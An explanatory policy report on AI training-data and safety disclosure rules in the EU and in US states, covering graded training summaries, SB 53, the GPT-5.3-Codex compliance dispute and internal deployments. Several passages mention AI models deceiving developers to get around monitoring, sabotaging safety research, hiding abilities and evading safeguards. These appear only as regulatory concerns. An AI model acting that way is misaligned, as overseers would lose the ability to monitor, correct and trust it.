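*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) counts only Microsoft's Phi as a failure. Microsoft left whole sections out of its file and answered a question about public data by saying that it follows the law on personal information. It may not have meant the file to be the required summary, since the file didn't mention the AI Act.

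A developer can get a high grade without disclosing much. Bria AI used only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail, and the graders skipped questions that did not apply. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores, which is weaker than the independent double scoring in the Stanford index. At least one total also seems to be wrong. The published method averages the section scores, which gives 83% for Bielik's usefulness, not the reported 71%.

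The large developers began publishing summaries of their training content around the time that fines became possible. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office gained its powers. The Dublin-based AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, counted 39 summaries and another 20 models that appeared to lack one, excluding older models with a 2027 deadline. By early December the lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

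The grades below are from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Hy3 | Tencent | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
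| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Signing the Code has made little visible difference. Meta and xAI, which rejected the relevant chapters, have grades similar to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. IBM and Writer signed the whole Code and came first and second in the Stanford index, but the group has found no summaries for IBM's recent Granite models or Writer's Palmyra X5 and X6. Either the companies have not published them or they are very hard to find. Summaries are often hard to find, and the researchers came across some companies' only by accident.

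In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek now have them too. DeepSeek received low grades despite its detailed technical reports, which mainly cover engineering rather than the data sources that the template focuses on.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

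Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later said that questions on safety had gone to about 10 companies, and questions on copyright and training data to about 20 (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The safety questions covered protection against model theft, monitoring after release, and how much access outside evaluators get. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work, which could eventually give evaluators a stronger position than they have under private agreements.

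The copyright requests went to developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't respond. The Commission can also test a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU. No fines have been reported so far.

### GPT-6 Astra's summary, field by field

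OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release. It follows the Commission's template.

| Field | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Provider | OpenAI Ireland |
| 1.2 Model | GPT-6 Astra, not a modification of an earlier model |
| 1.3 Amount and kind of data | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video; collected no later than 6 August 2026; strongest in English |
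| 2.1 Public datasets | Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and unnamed others |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Unnamed partners; "Other", instead of yes or no, on commercial licences |
| 2.3 Crawled websites | OpenAI's crawler GPTBot; about March 2013 to May 2026; types of website but no domain names |
| 2.4 User data | Conversations in products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
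| 2.5 Synthetic data | Output from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and from unnamed internal and third-party models |
| 2.6 Other sources | Material by OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals |
| 3.1 Opt-outs | GPTBot is designed to obey robots.txt |
| 3.2 Illegal content | Measures that "may include" filters, keyword rules and classifiers |

This is much more than Astra's system card includes about training data, but less than OpenAI published about GPT-3. The new size ranges are broad. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens and V4-Pro's 33 trillion would both fall in the top range, "more than 10 trillion", and the range below it covers 1 billion to 10 trillion. Reporting only the top range would not earn the Stanford index's point for data size, which requires a number given to one significant figure.

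One answer is odd because OpenAI did not exist until December 2015, so it can't have crawled any websites in March 2013. The company may have included pages collected by someone else's crawler, but GPTBot is the only crawler it names.

The most important omission is in field 2.3, where the Commission wants developers to list the top 10% of crawled domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies can list fewer. OpenAI instead describes categories such as patent repositories, government resources and community sites. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

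A regional newspaper that wants to know whether OpenAI trained Astra on its articles can check its server's records for visits by GPTBot and search Common Crawl for its pages. But it still won't know whether the articles are in Astra's training data, because OpenAI doesn't name the editions of Common Crawl it used and may have filtered the articles out before training. The newspaper can block GPTBot from future visits.

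### Rights holders and trade secrets

Copyright holders complained about the rules well before the first large developers complied. In March 2025, they said a draft of the Code "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" in enforcing their rights (Fortune, 2025). After the template appeared, Open Future objected in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office had settled for broad ranges instead of the exact figures the group had proposed for dataset size and composition.

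Industry mainly argues that the choice of data is a trade secret. Competitors could use a detailed list to find good sources, and use the proportions to decide how to combine them. The Act supports some limit on detail, since its preamble calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the template was designed to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. But the template requires less detail about licensed data than about crawled data, as Slaughter and May point out. This is reasonable, because a publisher that has signed a licence already knows about the arrangement.

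The argument for secrecy is strongest for data proportions and filtering methods, which rights holders rarely need. It is weaker for the names of crawled websites, because EU copyright law lets website owners opt out of data mining, and they can't tell whether a developer respected their opt-out if the list of sites is secret. A lookup service might satisfy both sides by letting verified website owners ask whether a developer had used their site, without giving competitors the whole list.

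In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that the EU's training data rules and a similar Californian law reveal what is in a dataset but not the practices and reasoning behind it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares such rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. According to WilmerHale, the European Commission will not audit the training content itself, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific advisers.

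### Has the law changed Mistral?

Mistral, a Paris company, is the best-known European developer of frontier models. Its disclosure was getting worse before enforcement began, with its score in the Stanford index falling by 37 points in 2025. In late 2025, Mistral briefly described its data in the technical documentation for new models, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that this description, like those from Google and OpenAI, was far less detailed than the template required.

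The law has since led to more disclosure. Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* covers the smallest of its Ministral 3 models, which went on the EU market on 2 December 2025. The summary was due that day, but the researchers found no summary from Mistral in January 2026. The archived copy dates from 3 August 2026, the day after enforcement began, so Mistral published the summary at least six weeks late and possibly eight months late.

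Mistral discloses that it used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including public datasets and user data. It also names an earlier model, Mistral Small 3.1, as the basis for Ministral 3. This only partly helps people trace the model's origins, because Mistral released Small 3.1 in March 2025, before the duties began, and doesn't have to publish a summary for it until August 2027.

AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* gives the model's summary a C for both transparency and usefulness, and notes that it lacks a list of crawled domains and a full list of large public datasets. In August, the group also criticised Mistral for not giving its crawler's name, which website owners need in order to block it. But it credited Mistral for publishing separate summaries for related models, whereas Google had used one document for a whole family. Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Large 3 also have summaries,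 but the group has found none for the coding models Devstral 2 and Devstral Small.

The law has had less visible effect on what Mistral publishes about safety. Mistral signed the Code's safety chapter, so it must give the AI Office a model report for any model with systemic risk, but the public may see only a summary or nothing. Mistral doesn't publish its training compute, so outsiders can't tell which of its models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

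## Disclosure law in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's documentation rules, but two California disclosure laws took effect on 1 January 2026. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers to publish information about severe risks, and Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires a summary of training data.

### What SB 53 requires

State Senator Scott Wiener first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after the technology industry objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom then convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53's disclosure rules build on the report's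 "trust but verify" approach. The new law left out SB 1047's third-party audits.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the problem the law is meant to ease. If policymakers act too early, they may lock in bad rules, and if they wait for better evidence, they may act too late. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the state office that receives developers' reports.)

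California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Frontier developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are classed as large frontier developers and have additional duties.

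| Information | Who must provide it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses and languages | All frontier developers | At or before release | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Large developers | At or before release | The public |
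| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated pretraining compute is less than a tenth of California's threshold, so the law probably doesn't cover that model, regardless of how many Californians use it. Outsiders can't make such an estimate for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

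A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic reported no injuries and found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins it disclosed in September, so they probably didn't qualify, and the company could probably have kept them private under the law.

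Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But the law requires only "summaries" of risk assessments, so they can also leave out details without marking a redaction.

SB 53's whistleblower protection applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. Other employees who discover a danger have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators.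 It therefore might not have helped Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI objected to Korbak's communication with METR.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and are at most $1 million per violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that partly address this. One sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and the other a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

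### GPT-6 Astra's card under SB 53

A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information. The table compares OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra with the main duties of a large developer, assuming Astra exceeds the compute threshold.

| Duty | Passage in the card that answers it |
|---|---|
| Summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk | The accounts of the browser attack and the biology tests |
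| Give the results | The ratings of Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology |
| State how far outside evaluators were involved | The findings of UK AISI, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio |
| Describe other steps taken under the safety framework | The summary of safeguards |

OpenAI published the card with the model, so it also met the deadline. Much of the card, such as the scores for health advice, goes beyond what the law requires. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose the number of weights, the architecture, the training compute, or the prompts and settings that outsiders would need to repeat the virology test. Its required disclosures would not have been enough to settle whether Astra's looped design made the model harder to monitor.

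SB 53 is stricter about timing. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, whatever it calls the release. If SB 53 had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the model "experimental" would not have excused the missing report. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model is exempt. The early access to Gemini 4 Argon that Google gave selected organisations may or may not qualify for this exemption.

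### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance began about a month after SB 53 took effect. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. SB 53 makes such a breach illegal.

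GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires such models to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* card describes other protections, such as letting users choose which websites the model can visit, but these address different problems, including leaked passwords and malicious instructions on web pages.

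OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had included this interpretation in the card. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of internal experts that the model lacked such autonomy, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

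The Midas Project reads the High rating alone as triggering the safeguards, while under OpenAI's reading, whether they apply depends on an ability that the company can test only indirectly. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

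SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not failures to follow the framework. If the Midas Project's reading is right, an honest misunderstanding might therefore reduce OpenAI's penalty without removing the violation. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No enforcement action has been reported.

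The case also gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break. Ziosi and colleagues list the necessary level of detail among the questions California still has to settle. The law also doesn't set a minimum length for release documents. According to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a 212-page system card, while OpenAI published much less for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released the same day.

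### AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available in California to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on a particular drawing. A company's summary may name a dataset's source and when the company collected it, which would let the illustrator check whether the drawing was available from that source at the time. But the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, and the illustrator learns very little if the summary names only a broad source, such as the public web.

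xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out its three arguments. One is that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by forcing the company to speak. The others are that it destroys the value of trade secrets without compensation and that it is too vague.

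In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. He criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he also wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning. That was not enough, because a company seeking this kind of order has to show that it is likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the ruling did not declare the law constitutional.

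xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The main issue is how strictly the judges should test the law:

- xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few disclosure laws would survive.
- Judge Bernal used intermediate scrutiny, under which California has to show a substantial interest in the disclosure.
- California wants a more lenient test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports this for laws that help people get accurate information about commercial products.

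A ruling on 9 November gives some indication of how the court may decide. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026), the judges let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. They blocked both a separate law on climate-related risks and the rules on emissions by suppliers and customers, which reveal less about a company's own business.

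Disclosing training data seems closer to disclosing a company's own emissions, because it concerns how the company made its product. SB 53 might be easier to challenge, since a summary of catastrophic risks partly resembles the climate-risk reports that the court blocked. California could answer that SB 53 mainly covers tests a developer has already run on its own model. A broad free-speech ruling for xAI could also threaten the disclosure laws in New York and Illinois.

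*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November. The judges had not published a decision by 28 November, so AB 2013 remained in force, including against xAI.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after lawmakers amended it to be more like California's SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315, which has the same compute and revenue thresholds.

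| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory independent audits | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

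New York gives more power to its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Davis Polk (2026) notes that the department can write detailed rules. Large developers must tell it who owns them and help pay for its work. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company handles each topic, while SB 53 requires only a description of the company's approach. New York's wording could make vague promises like the disputed one in OpenAI's framework harder to defend.

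Illinois' audit requirement most directly addresses the criticism that nobody checks compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest, and the publication of their reports. It also presents anonymous internal reporting with monthly updates as an improvement on California's SB 53, but that law already requires both.

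### Federal opposition and a secret testing framework

The federal government has tried to limit state laws without replacing them. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the government would need to win in court or persuade Congress to act. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 remain law.

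Wiener said in February that it was "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same. He suggested SB 53 as a national standard. In late September, the heads of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

The White House has a framework for testing frontier models before release that companies can choose to join. Axios reported on 4 August 2026 that the updated version would not be made public. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, discusses the report in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Homeland Security Newswire). He writes that the government will not disclose which companies are covered, what criteria it uses, who its "trusted partners" are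 or how it reaches its conclusions.

There is a security case for some of this secrecy. Attackers could learn from a detailed test report which methods work, and a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass. Londoño accepts that the government should withhold information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

That argument doesn't cover the definition of a "covered model" or the general criteria. Unless outsiders can see these, they can't judge whether the tests are any good, or whether a company passed because of its political connections. They would have the same doubts if the government restricted a model, as it did with export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The US government has already shown that partial disclosure is possible. Its CAISI published Kimi K3's hacking scores without any working attacks.

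### Models that stay inside the company

California's SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the developer makes it available to others. If a company finishes a model in January, uses it to write training code for its successors, and releases a weaker version in October, it has no duty to publish anything about either model before October. The state might receive three confidential summaries of the risks from internal use by then, but the public report would only need to cover the weaker version.

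In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that SB 53 does not specify what those summaries should say about how the company uses its models. They propose disclosures about any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if the public can use it too.

| Subject | Examples of what developers should disclose |
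|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research ability; share of the company's internal computing spent running them |
| Use | Tasks; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews |
| Safeguards | Monitoring methods; whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors |
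| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour |

These disclosures could expose trade secrets, and details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. Charnock and colleagues therefore want companies to publish only general summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. A company could also delay revealing how an internal model relates to its public ones. They argue that such disclosures are practical because companies already make some of them. Anthropic, for example, published test results for its Mythos model before release and reported that staff using Mythos Preview estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity.

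Racing is a harder problem. If a company announced that it was moving much of its computing power to internal AI research, competitors might rush to do the same, even without learning its methods. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting such figures in a form that hides the exact amounts, or giving them only to regulators and to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. This would reduce the pressure on competitors, but the public would have to trust that somebody was examining the figures.

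California's law gives little assurance of that. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports and publish anonymous, combined information about them each year, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly require it to review or report on the summaries of internal use. New York's office will have more freedom, since its annual reports, which begin in 2028, can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models unless it would compromise trade secrets or security.
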